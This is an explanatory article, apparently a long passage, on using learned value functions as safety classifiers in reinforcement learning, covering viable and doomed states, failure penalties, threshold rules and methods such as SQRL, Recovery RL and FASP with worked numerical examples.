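# Learned value functions as safety classifiers in reinforcement learning

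## What does it mean to use a value function as a safety classifier?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated factory or a robot's workspace. Many agents also learn to predict how well things will go from a given situation. This prediction is called a value function, and the network that learns it is called the critic. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who try to keep agents from doing damage during and after training, also use the critic as a classifier. They compare its score for a proposed action with a threshold and treat the action as safe on one side and unsafe on the other. How well the critic classifies actions depends first on the signal it learned from.

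### Value functions and critics

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy, written π. The agent's training goal is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

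G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is near 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as a near one. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

The agent does not have to wait until the end of a run to learn these numbers, because values at neighbouring steps must fit together. The Bellman equation states how:

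Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E is the average over random outcomes. The value of the current state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) calls this a "one-step consistency condition". A training algorithm enforces it by moving the critic's estimate for the current step slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next step. Over many updates, the effect of a crash spreads back from the state where it happened to the states that led there.

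In actor-critic methods, a second network, the actor, represents the policy, and training pushes it towards actions that the critic scores highly. Such an agent already has a critic, so basing a safety check on it seems to require little extra work.

### Viable and doomed states

A safety problem starts with a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. For a car, these are collisions. A system can stay out of the failure set at the next step and still be unable to avoid it later. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but nothing it can do will prevent the collision. Such a state is doomed, whereas a state is viable if at least one policy avoids failure from there forever. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues,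 2021) follows control theory in calling the set of all viable states the viability kernel. In robotics, doomed states are called inevitable collision states, as in the title of the paper *Inevitable Collision States*.

The doomed region reaches further beyond the failure set at higher speeds, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared and has no room to swerve needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 12 from 50 km/h. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall at 100 km/h, and the agent driving it makes a decision every tenth of a second. If the agent brakes at once, the car stops with less than 2 metres to spare. If it holds its speed for one more step, the car is about 47 metres away and doomed. Even with full braking from there, it hits the wall about three seconds later at about 14 km/h.

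Holding speed was the unsafe action, although nothing bad happened immediately. An action is unsafe if it leads to a failed or doomed state. When outcomes are random, almost every action has some chance of failure, so an action counts as unsafe if that chance exceeds a stated tolerance.

The boundary of the doomed region can be calculated with a line of arithmetic for one car and one wall, but nobody can calculate it for most systems. LaValle writes that motion planners do not compute the region because it is too complicated, and that no practical method can accurately determine whether a state lies inside it. A learned score might provide such a method.

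### The threshold rule and its two errors

If the training signal is 1 when the system enters the failure set and 0 at every other step, the value function Q(s,a) is a discounted probability of failure after taking action a in state s. The classifier accepts the action if Q(s,a) ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) uses this rule. Its agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and, if none passes, takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

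When a high score means safety, the classifier accepts actions that score above a threshold instead of below it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy, the reset policy, to return the robot to its starting condition. The agent may take an action only if the reset policy's value for that action is above a minimum, Q_min.

The threshold ε means little without the discount factor γ. Massiani and colleagues show that in a deterministic system the discounted risk equals γ raised to the number of steps before failure, and is zero exactly when the system never fails. The car hits the wall about 31 steps after the decision that makes the crash unavoidable. A perfect critic assigns that decision a risk of about 0.73 when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.04 when γ is 0.9, so a threshold of 0.1 would wrongly classify it as safe in the second case.

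Viability also depends on the best policy anyone could follow, whereas Q measures risk under the policy the agent actually follows after the action. If an exact critic gives zero risk, the state is viable, because the agent's own policy keeps it safe. A high score doesn't prove that the state is unviable, since the agent's policy may be reckless when a safer one exists. Eysenbach and colleagues had the same problem when determining whether a robot was truly stuck. They could not test every possible policy, so they declared a state irreversible after their own reset policy had failed a set number of times.

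The classifier can accept an unsafe action (a false acceptance) or reject a safe one (a false rejection). A false acceptance can lead to harm, which in the experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues meant a hard reset, where a person would have to restore the environment by hand. A false rejection limits the agent's progress. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) saw this with a simulated gas turbine in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the agent a backup policy that takes over to steer the system back to safety. When they trained that policy on a short demonstration instead of using a ready-made controller, their safety function ruled out actions earlier than necessary and the agent explored a smaller region. Neither version damaged the turbine.

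Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, in proportions that vary. In a small grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues raised Q_min from 0 to 0.4 and cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the time needed to solve the task. This result supports being cautious by default, but a grid world is about the easiest case. For harder tasks, they trained several critics and compared ways of combining them. They expected that stopping the agent whenever any critic's value fell below Q_min would reduce hard resets but might leave the agent unable to explore. Stopping it only when every critic's value fell below Q_min would allow more exploration but lead to more hard resets.

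### Why labels for single steps are not enough

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that an ordinary classifier, trained on steps that are each labelled as a failure or not, can learn the label of a single time step but not the chance of failure over all the steps that follow, which a value function can estimate. For example, if a car 50 metres from a wall held its speed, a classifier trained to detect crashes would label that decision safe. It would also label the next thirty decisions safe, and would detect a failure only when the car hit the wall.

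The gas turbine is a harder case because states that lead unavoidably to damage can have high rewards. Its state consists of a fuel level and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can wreck the machine. Reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and Hans and colleagues count any step with a reward below −1 as damage. By their equations, a step that ends with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 4 earns a reward of about 3, while the optimal policy averages 1.166. But the agent can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step, and at that fuel level the humming nearly doubles each step, so two steps later the reward is below −1 whatever the agent does. A label based on the current reward would mark this state as one of the best available.

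In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human watch an agent play Atari games for four and a half hours and block every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. Ordinary supervised learning works here because the human has already predicted which actions lead to catastrophe. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold so that it would very rarely allow a catastrophic action, even if it also blocked some safe ones, as long as the agent could still learn the game. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent mastered the game without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

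The Atari experiment used only catastrophes that a player can still avert at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues explain that losing a point in Pong often can't be averted this way, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. An overseer would need a deep understanding of the game to label that mistake correctly. A value function can in principle find it without an overseer, because repeated Bellman updates carry the loss back through those frames. However, Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent learning online from only a failure signal has to fail a few times before it can predict anything, whereas the human in the Atari experiment could block the first catastrophe.

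### Which signal, and for what purpose

Critics used for safety differ in what they learn from. A reward critic learns from the task reward alone, so danger affects its score only by reducing the reward. A penalised critic learns from the reward minus a penalty p for failure. This is the common shortcut because it needs no second network. A safety critic learns only from a safety signal, such as failure, distance to danger, or cost (a separate number that records harm at each step).

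Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the basic argument for keeping the signals separate. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode. The return measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake. They also object that a large penalty will generally make the best policy avoid the explosion but leaves the size of the remaining risk unknown. For example, a penalised score of 5 can mean a guaranteed reward of 5, or a reward of 10 with a 5% chance of a penalty of 100. No threshold on that score can distinguish the two cases, whereas an undiscounted failure critic would assign 0 to the first and 0.05 to the second.

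Geibel and Wysotzki treat risk as a second value function, with a signal of 1 for reaching an error state and no discounting, so the value is exactly the probability of ending in an error state. Geibel had proposed this notion of risk in 2001. In 2008 Hans and colleagues combined a learned safety function with a backup policy, and in 2017 Eysenbach and colleagues aborted episodes when the value of a reset policy was low. The term "safety critic" appeared in several papers from 2020. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a safety critic where failures were tolerable and reused it on riskier tasks. Bharadhwaj and colleagues built a conservative critic, which deliberately overestimates risk. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used a threshold on the critic's estimate to divide all state-action pairs into a safe set and a recovery set, and handed control to a separate recovery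 policy whenever the agent proposed an action in the recovery set.

These systems also use the score in different ways, which require different levels of accuracy. The simplest use is ranking, where the system picks the candidate action with the lowest predicted risk. The critic only has to get the order right, so a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere does not change the choice.

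The score can also constrain training, when the learning algorithm keeps the policy's average predicted risk below a limit. Overestimates in some states can then offset underestimates in others when the risk is averaged. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) classes constraints of this type as soft, because they shape the final policy without blocking any particular action during training.

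A veto at run time stops the action, and the survey counts such checks, known as safety filters, among the hard constraints. Thananjeyan and colleagues use their critic this way without changing the task policy's objective, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues use one critic both to constrain training and to screen actions. A veto requires the most accuracy from the critic, because the score has to fall on the correct side of the threshold for the specific action in the agent's current state. A critic that is accurate on average does not help the car at 50 metres if it is wrong about that step.

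## Can one score trained on reward and penalties separate safe from unsafe actions?

A penalised critic's score depends on both future reward and future failure, so a low score can mean either danger or little reward ahead. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues proved that with a large enough penalty, every state where failure is unavoidable scores lower than every state where it can be avoided, so a threshold can separate them. The proof applies to deterministic systems with exact values, and the threshold depends on the task reward. When outcomes are random, there may be no suitable threshold.

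### How large the penalty must be

Massiani and colleagues start from the problem that the designer really wants to solve, which is to maximise the return G using only policies that avoid the failure set forever. Constrained problems like this are hard, so designers often drop the constraint and subtract a penalty p when the system fails. The best achievable score from a state s is then

V_p(s) = max [G − p·ρ]

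The maximum is over all policies, and ρ is the discounted risk of failure.

A policy that never fails pays no penalty, however large p is. From a viable state, raising p therefore lowers the score only until a safe policy becomes the best choice. After that the score stays at V(s), the best return that any safe policy can achieve. From a doomed state every policy fails, so the score keeps falling as p grows. Eventually the highest score of any doomed state drops below the lowest score of any viable state:

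max V_p(doomed) < min V(viable)

When the system moves in discrete steps, the condition also has to cover the reward for the action that crosses the boundary. If R_unsafe is the largest reward for any unsafe action and R_safe the smallest reward for any safe one, it becomes

R_unsafe + γ·max V_p(doomed) < R_safe + γ·min V(viable)

When this holds, every optimal policy for the penalised problem stays in the viable states. It is therefore safe, and no other safe policy achieves a higher return.

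The main theorem states that a finite penalty is always enough, provided that every doomed state leads to failure within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the agent does. The agent can then earn at most R, the largest reward available in the doomed region, for T + 1 steps, and discounting shrinks the penalty by a factor of γ^T at worst. Putting these limits into the condition gives

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_unsafe − R_safe)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

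where V_min is the lowest value of any viable state. Every penalty above p* works.

A penalty below p* can make a doomed state score higher than a viable one. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a viable state earns 0 forever, so it scores 0. A doomed state earns 1 on each of the next five steps and then incurs a penalty of p, so it scores 4.90 − 0.951p. With a penalty of 3, the doomed state scores about 2.05, and an agent that maximises the score will go there and fail. The viable state scores higher only when p exceeds 5.15. The formula gives about 7.2 in this case, because it also allows for a reward of 1 on the action that enters the doomed region and another on the failing step. The formula's penalty is always large enough, but it may be larger than necessary.

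Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived a similar bound. In their version a failed system stays failed and pays a penalty C at every step forever, which adds up to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). Let all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let H be the largest number of steps from an unsafe action to the failure. In any state, safe actions then outscore unsafe ones if

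C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The table compares the two bounds when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the lowest viable value is 0. Here H is T + 1 because it also counts the unsafe action.

| γ | T | Single penalty p* | Penalty per step C | C as a single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 12.7 | 0.117 | 11.7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 68.0 | 0.670 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22.9 | 2.19 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2,147 | 214.6 | 2,146 |

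Once C is converted to a single penalty, the bounds differ by 1, which is the reward that p* allows for on the failing step. A penalty copied from one paper into code written for the other would be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100.

The table also shows that the required penalty depends heavily on the time to failure. Dividing by γ^T makes the penalty grow exponentially with T, and much faster for a short-sighted agent. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf, using a deliberately bad reward. The robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. The shelf takes 5 units of time to cross. With a planning horizon of 1 unit, their formula requires a penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and about 39 if it lasts 3. They conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer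 should penalise the earlier one. For the robot, that means penalising the moment it leaves the shelf instead of the impact. This advice only helps a designer who already knows that some states are doomed.

A longer horizon reduces the required penalty, but only up to a point. For the fall that lasts 1 unit, the penalty drops from about 16.5 to 4.4 as the horizon grows from 0.3 to 1, but is 5.4 at a horizon of 10. At that longer horizon, the robot counts more of the losses it will suffer on the way across the shelf, which lowers the value of staying safe.

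A designer can rarely calculate p*, because the formula needs the longest time to failure and the lowest value of any viable state. Finding either requires much of the knowledge the classifier is supposed to supply. Some models have no longest time to failure. In a common model of walking robots, for example, some unavoidable falls take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues treat this as a flaw of the model, since computations with similar models show that any walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. Their condition also requires the score to jump at the boundary between viable and doomed states. Smooth dynamics in continuous time make the score continuous, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

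### Safe choices do not guarantee a working threshold

For a policy to be safe, the highest-scoring action in each viable state must be safe. For a classifier that uses the same threshold in every state, every safe action must score higher than every unsafe action, including those in other states.

Suppose that near its goal, an agent has a safe action that scores 20 and an unsafe action that scores 5, because the agent would collect a lot of reward before failing. Far from the goal, the safe action scores 2 and the unsafe one −3. An agent that always picks the highest score behaves safely in both places. But a threshold of 2 or less accepts the unsafe action near the goal, and a threshold above 2 rejects the safe action far from it. An engineer who tested this agent would see no failures and might wrongly conclude that its critic could screen another policy's actions.

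Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe if all its optimal policies are safe and as good as any safe policy can be, which only concerns the choice within each state. Their result on thresholds needs the stronger condition that all doomed states score below all viable ones. Any threshold α above the highest doomed score and no higher than the lowest viable score then recovers the viability kernel exactly:

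viable states = {s : V_p(s) ≥ α}

The discrete-time condition does the same for actions by putting the Q-value of every unsafe action below that of every safe one. So a single score can be a perfect classifier if the penalty is large enough, the values are exact and the threshold is in the right range.

The bound by Thomas and colleagues also provides a threshold, although they state it as a ranking of actions within a state. Their proof shows that every unsafe action scores below r_min/(1 − γ) and every safe action scores at least that much, because the lowest reward, received forever with discounting, adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The threshold is 0 if the lowest reward is 0, and −10 if the lowest reward is −0.1 and γ is 0.99.

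Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the agent scores each action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, any action that scores at least r_min/(1 − γ) is safe. The critic they tested lacks this guarantee because they trained it on the average prediction of several models. They did not use the worst case because it made the agent too cautious to explore.

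### Why the threshold moves with the task

The upper limit for the threshold is the lowest value of any viable state, which consists entirely of task reward. Changing the reward can therefore move the threshold without changing the failure set or the system's dynamics.

In the earlier example, with γ at 0.99 and a failure penalty of 10, the viable state scores 0 and the doomed state about −4.6, so a threshold of 0 separates them. If the designer then subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step to make the agent hurry, the viable state's score drops to −10 because the deductions never end. The doomed state's score drops only to about −5.1 because failure ends the deductions after five steps. The doomed state now scores higher than the viable one, although the danger hasn't changed, and no threshold can put them on the correct sides until the designer raises the failure penalty above 15.15.

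Massiani and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated satellite that can push itself towards or away from a planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They kept the failure set and the discount factor of 0.6 fixed, changed the reward, and computed exact values on a grid of about 120,000 states. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, a penalty of 1 was enough, and any threshold between −0.0054 and 0 recovered the viable states. The second reward gave 1 whenever the satellite was near the target height, regardless of its speed. In some of those states, the satellite was moving too fast to avoid failure, and the required penalty rose to 111. The third reward subtracted points for high speed and for thrust. This lowered the value of viable states, so the required penalty was 136 and the threshold had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53.

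With the third reward, a threshold of 0 would reject many viable states. A larger penalty wouldn't fix this, because the scores of viable states no longer depend on the penalty. It would only lower the scores of doomed states and widen the range downwards from −4.53. The classifier might not even be usable as a cautious one, because Massiani and colleagues warn that there may be no policy that keeps the satellite inside the smaller set of states that a threshold of 0 accepts.

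They also describe two changes that never increase the required penalty: adding positive rewards in viable states and adding negative rewards in doomed ones. Positive rewards in doomed states and negative rewards in viable ones can increase it. Both are common, because designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning and usually don't know where the boundary between viable and doomed states lies. If all rewards are zero or positive, a threshold of 0 still works once the penalty is large enough.

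Without a task reward, the threshold can be set in advance. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, give the agent 1 for every step outside the failure set and 0 on failure, which ends the run. A viable state then has a value of exactly 1/(1 − γ), and a doomed state that must fail within H steps has a value of at most (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and H at 10, viable states score 100 and doomed states at most 9.6. By their theorem, a threshold midway between these values still separates viable from doomed states when the critic's errors are up to about 45 in every state. In the satellite example with the third reward, the gap between viable and doomed values was only 0.01 at the smallest sufficient penalty. But a critic trained on survival alone has no information about the task, so the agent needs another critic to pursue it.

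### Why one number cannot hold both return and risk

So far, every action has led either to certain failure or to a state from which the agent can certainly avoid it. When outcomes are random, a safety requirement usually allows some small risk. Suppose that the penalty for failure is 100 and the agent has three actions. The first returns 10 with no risk of failure, the second returns 11 with a 1% risk, and the third returns 20 with a 10% risk. Subtracting the expected penalties of 0, 1 and 10 gives all three a score of 10. If the tolerance is 5%, the classifier should accept the first two and reject the third, but it cannot separate them because their scores are the same.

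Changing the penalty breaks the tie, but never in favor of the second action, which has the best return within the tolerance. Below 100 the third action scores highest, and above 100 the first does. If the second action returned 10.5 instead of 11, it would not even tie for the highest score. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm of the same name for problems with a limit on the probability of failure, includes a similar three-action example. There, the chosen action changes from the riskiest to the most cautious as the penalty passes 125. The paper credits Undurti and How with showing in 2010 that in some problems no penalty produces the best permitted policy.

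One can search for a penalty that keeps the risk within the limit. *Vulcan* describes how Geibel and Wysotzki solved the penalised problem repeatedly, reducing the penalty for as long as the resulting policies stayed within the limit. However, the search requires measuring each policy's risk separately, because the penalised score doesn't show it.

Massiani and colleagues argue that their result does not extend to problems that allow some risk of failure. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The best policy within the risk limit takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent scores highest by always taking the risky action, and with a penalty above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 gives the same score, so an agent that always fails does as well as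 one that keeps to the limit. Strong duality, a standard theorem in constrained optimisation, guarantees that the right policy is among those that tie, but the score does not favour it over the others.

A tolerance of zero avoids this problem because it rules out particular actions. Deleting every action that leaves the viable states gives an ordinary reward problem, and a large penalty has the same effect. A tolerance of 1% applies to the whole policy. The agent may use it in one state or spread it over many, so it cannot be expressed by forbidding individual actions. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to random disturbances if some policy can avoid failure under all of them. If no policy can, they expect penalties to make the resulting policy worse at its task.

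Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes in an appendix but don't test it. They call an action unsafe if its risk of failure is at least t even under the best later decisions, and they assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. They note that q cannot exceed t. But the formula for the required penalty divides by qγ^H − t, which is then negative, and if rewards are zero or positive, no penalty satisfies the original inequality. The penalty would have to rank a safe action with a risk just below t above an unsafe one with a risk just above t. The two actions have almost the same expected penalty, so the unsafe one can score higher if its reward is modestly larger.

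One way around the difficulty is to ask for the lowest possible risk instead of setting a tolerance. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proves that a finite penalty achieves this for any task reward within a given range. The penalty must exceed the width of that range times the diameter, divided by the controllability. The diameter is the longest expected time to reach an end state, and the controllability is the smallest difference in failure probability between any two policies, measured in the state where they differ most. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 1 and the diameter is 20 steps, the penalty must exceed 22 when the controllability is 1, but 220 when it is 0.1. Read literally, the definition makes the controllability zero whenever two different policies are equally safe in every state, so the theorem excludes many ordinary tasks.

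Their practical algorithm instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the critic has predicted so far. In a grid world with lava, it learned larger penalties as the agent's moves became more random. In a harder simulated navigation task, where any collision ended the run, it failed much less often than an ordinary agent with a fixed penalty of 1 per collision and two agents trained under an explicit cost limit, but it also earned less reward. These results concern the policy rather than the score, which still mixes risk with reward in a state where even the most careful policy fails 5% of the time.

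Penalties can enforce a tolerance if the critic also receives the cost accumulated so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds this cost to the state and proves that, above a certain penalty weight, every optimal policy keeps the probability of exceeding the cost limit within the tolerance. Penalties are therefore more useful for training than the three-action example suggests. But the critic still outputs one sum of reward and penalties, and an action's risk cannot be determined from that sum.

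### What very large penalties do to a critic

A designer who doesn't know p* could choose an enormous penalty, which does no harm in theory but can make it hard for a critic to represent the full range of scores accurately. When γ is 0.9 and T is 50, the required penalty is 2,147. A doomed state one step from failure then scores about −1,930, a doomed state 50 steps from failure can score as high as −1.1, and the lowest viable state scores 0. An error of only 0.1% of the largest magnitude would exceed the gap between the last two. Warnings about the distant doomed states would also be the most useful, because the agent can still avoid entering them.

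Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the learning problem numerically unstable, so they recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. In experiments in the lava grid world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues found that raising the penalty C substantially reduced the number of safety violations by simulated robots, but also slowed the growth of their rewards.

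The best penalty size also varies by task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes agents with a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and uses a separate critic to learn penalties for these interventions. Learning was stable on a pendulum at every penalty weight tested, while a simulated quadrotor needed high weights. A low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the agent and its goal. Reward and safety conflicted most in this task, since the most rewarding actions were usually unsafe, and strong penalties were also hardest to learn from there.

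A sharp jump in the values can itself cause errors. *One for All* (2026) examined a trained model on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. The values were around 100, and the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation stayed at around 10, which the paper attributes to large jumps in the value function. The evidence is indirect because these jumps came from the task reward, not a failure penalty, but a penalised critic needs a jump at the boundary of the doomed region for its threshold to work. The paper reports that rescaling the rewards helps, but this has a limit for a safety threshold because it shrinks the gap between viable and doomed states by the same factor as the penalty.

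Many current algorithms also reward the agent for keeping its choices random, which is called entropy regularisation. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained problem exactly, because the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. A large enough finite penalty still makes the right action the most likely one, and larger penalties bring the whole policy as close to the constrained solution as the designer wants. The required penalty is smaller if the safety signal flags unavoidable failures before they happen, which matches the advice from the shelf example.

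Penalties have nevertheless worked well in practice. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods found policies that met the safety limits and outperformed a well-known algorithm designed for constraints. This is evidence that penalties can lead agents to make good choices, but a critic can support good choices even if no threshold on its scores separates safe actions from unsafe ones. The theorem about choices has also not been proven for neural networks. It relies on the penalty lowering the scores of doomed states without affecting those of viable ones, but in a network the same weights produce both. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty keeps agents that use neural networks safe.

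### Labelling danger first and lowering the reward score afterwards

FASP, a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, reverses the order by first identifying unsafe actions and then lowering their reward scores. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) label each recorded action by the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow it, and train a separate classifier on these labels. A generative model then produces further examples, including unsafe actions and actions unlike any in the data. For these examples, training pushes the reward critic's average score below a cap and a cost critic's average score above a minimum.

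The cap is the bound from Thomas and colleagues with the sign reversed:

cap < r_max − (r_max − r_min)/γ^H

Tao and colleagues state that every safe action then has a higher reward score than every unsafe action in the same state. Their proof treats the cap as a reward received at every step after failure, but the training rule applies it to the average Q-value, which is a sum over all future steps. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, γ is 0.99 and H is 11, the formula gives a cap of about −1.1. A safe action that earns −1 forever has a Q-value of −100, so an unsafe action with a Q-value of −2 satisfies the cap and still scores higher than the safe one. To guarantee the order, the cap would have to be −100 and apply to each unsafe action individually, because an average can meet the cap even when a few actions exceed it.

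FASP did well in tests despite the gap in the proof. Over nine simulated tasks, it averaged a cost of 0.08, where anything below 1 counted as safe, and a reward of 0.72 on a normalised scale. The next safest method averaged a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.48. Two methods earned slightly more reward than FASP, but their average costs were over the limit. The results don't show that a lowered reward score can detect danger, since FASP also used a cost critic and a classifier. When Tao and colleagues changed the threshold for the classifier's labels to cover 14 steps ahead instead of one, the cost in a driving task fell from 2.40 to 0.02 and the reward fell from 1.03 to 0.67.

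## How does a critic learn to predict failure?

A critic that learns only from failures can measure risk alone, because its score doesn't combine danger with reward. In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues helped establish the safety critic with SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Its score is a discounted probability of failure, so it depends on how the agent will behave later and on how heavily training discounts distant failures. Other designs reward survival instead, which gives similar information on a different scale.

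### Training on failures alone

Engineers can easily recognise a fallen robot or a dropped object, but they struggle to list in advance all the conditions that lead there. SQRL needs only an indicator I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the run. After each recorded step from s to s′, training moves the critic's score for the action towards a target:

target = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ·Q(s′,a′)

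Here a′ is the agent's next action. The target is 1 in a failed state, and in any other state it is γ times the score of the next step. SQRL's default γ is 0.7, so an action that leads straight to a fall ends up with a score of 0.7. The action before it scores 0.49 and the one before that 0.34. If an action only sometimes leads to a fall, repeated updates average the outcomes.

A warning of failure moves back only one step per update, and each update passes on any error in the critic's estimate for the next step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) name both as weaknesses of one-step training. Their critic, which predicts the worst future safety margin, learns from sequences of many steps instead.

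The SQRL critic then restricts the policy. The agent draws several candidate actions, discards those with a predicted risk above ε (0.1 by default), and chooses among the rest according to the original policy. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions usually steadied the robot but made it lose further reward for the rest of the run. This procedure is called masking and, unlike Recovery RL, needs no second policy.

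In the first of two training phases, called pre-training, the agent practises an easier or less dangerous task where failures are tolerable, such as running slowly in a simulator. The learning algorithm rewards the agent for varying its actions so that it encounters many kinds of failure. Between rounds of ordinary training, the agent does some runs with the mask on, and the critic learns from these. During pre-training, the agent also favours actions with a predicted risk just below ε, because data from near the threshold is the most useful for telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

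In fine-tuning, the agent keeps its policy and critic and moves to the task where failures matter. The mask screens every action. Training also adds the term λ(ε − Q(s,a)) to the policy's objective, where λ is a multiplier, so that the policy learns to propose actions that the mask will accept.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. All the methods they compared learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL stayed safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%.
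- A four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and an agent with the same pre-training but no safety critic fell about three times as often.
- A robot hand with five fingers had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the agent without a safety critic became better at the task.

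Srinivasan and colleagues report that the critic made the hand too cautious. On the other two tasks, it improved safety without making the agent too cautious. It also made the quadruped's learning faster and steadier, since falls end a run early and slow the agent's progress.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that masking keeps the policy's discounted failure probability within ε throughout fine-tuning. The proof assumes a perfect critic and pre-training data that covers everything the agent encounters later. It also assumes that in every state that has not failed, some action has a chance of leading to another state that has not failed. In a deterministic system, this means the agent can always avoid failure, which excludes the cases where looking ahead matters most. They did not require these assumptions to hold in their experiments, so the low fall rates are evidence about the method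 but not about the theorem.

### Whose future the score describes

The target contains the next action a′, so the score depends on the policy that picks it. Suppose an action leads safely to a new state, but the policy is still almost random and its next action causes a fall 30% of the time. With γ at 0.7, the first action scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.15, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects it. If a trained policy falls only 2% of the time from that state and is safe afterwards, the same action scores about 0.01.

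Many algorithms reuse stored experience, including runs from the start of training, when the agent behaved recklessly. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that even a cautious action can look unsafe in such data, because risky actions came after it. The resulting critic is pessimistic by accident, unlike a conservative critic, which is deliberately trained to overestimate risk.

The critic is meant to predict the future of the masked agent. This is circular, because the mask depends on the critic's scores and the scores depend on the mask. The researchers therefore alternate between updating the policy and the critic, and they keep a small separate store of recent masked runs for training the critic. In a test with the quadruped, training the critic online made the fall rate steadier during pre-training and increased the reward during fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the higher reward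 to a less pessimistic critic.

The implementation departs from the theory by drawing the next action a′ from the policy without the mask when it computes the target. Early in training the critic rates most actions as dangerous, and Srinivasan and colleagues explain that using the mask would make it wrongly reject most of the safe ones. The critic therefore predicts the risk for an agent that takes one action and then stops filtering. If the filter works, the real agent is safer than that, so the critic should tend to reject safe actions. This fits the excess caution in the cube task, although the experiments did not test for a connection.

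Failure is easier to predict for a policy that no longer changes. Chen and colleagues train a humanoid robot to walk before learning a safety score for the finished policy. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) studies humanoid acrobatics, where the robot can either continue a movement or abort it. The paper trains one predictor for each of these two policies, on separate simulated runs that begin in states where that policy would take over. At every control step, the predictors estimate how likely each policy is to avoid failure, and the robot uses the estimates to decide when to switch. A single score would not be enough, because one policy can be safe in a state where the other is bound to fail.

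### How discounting mixes delay with probability

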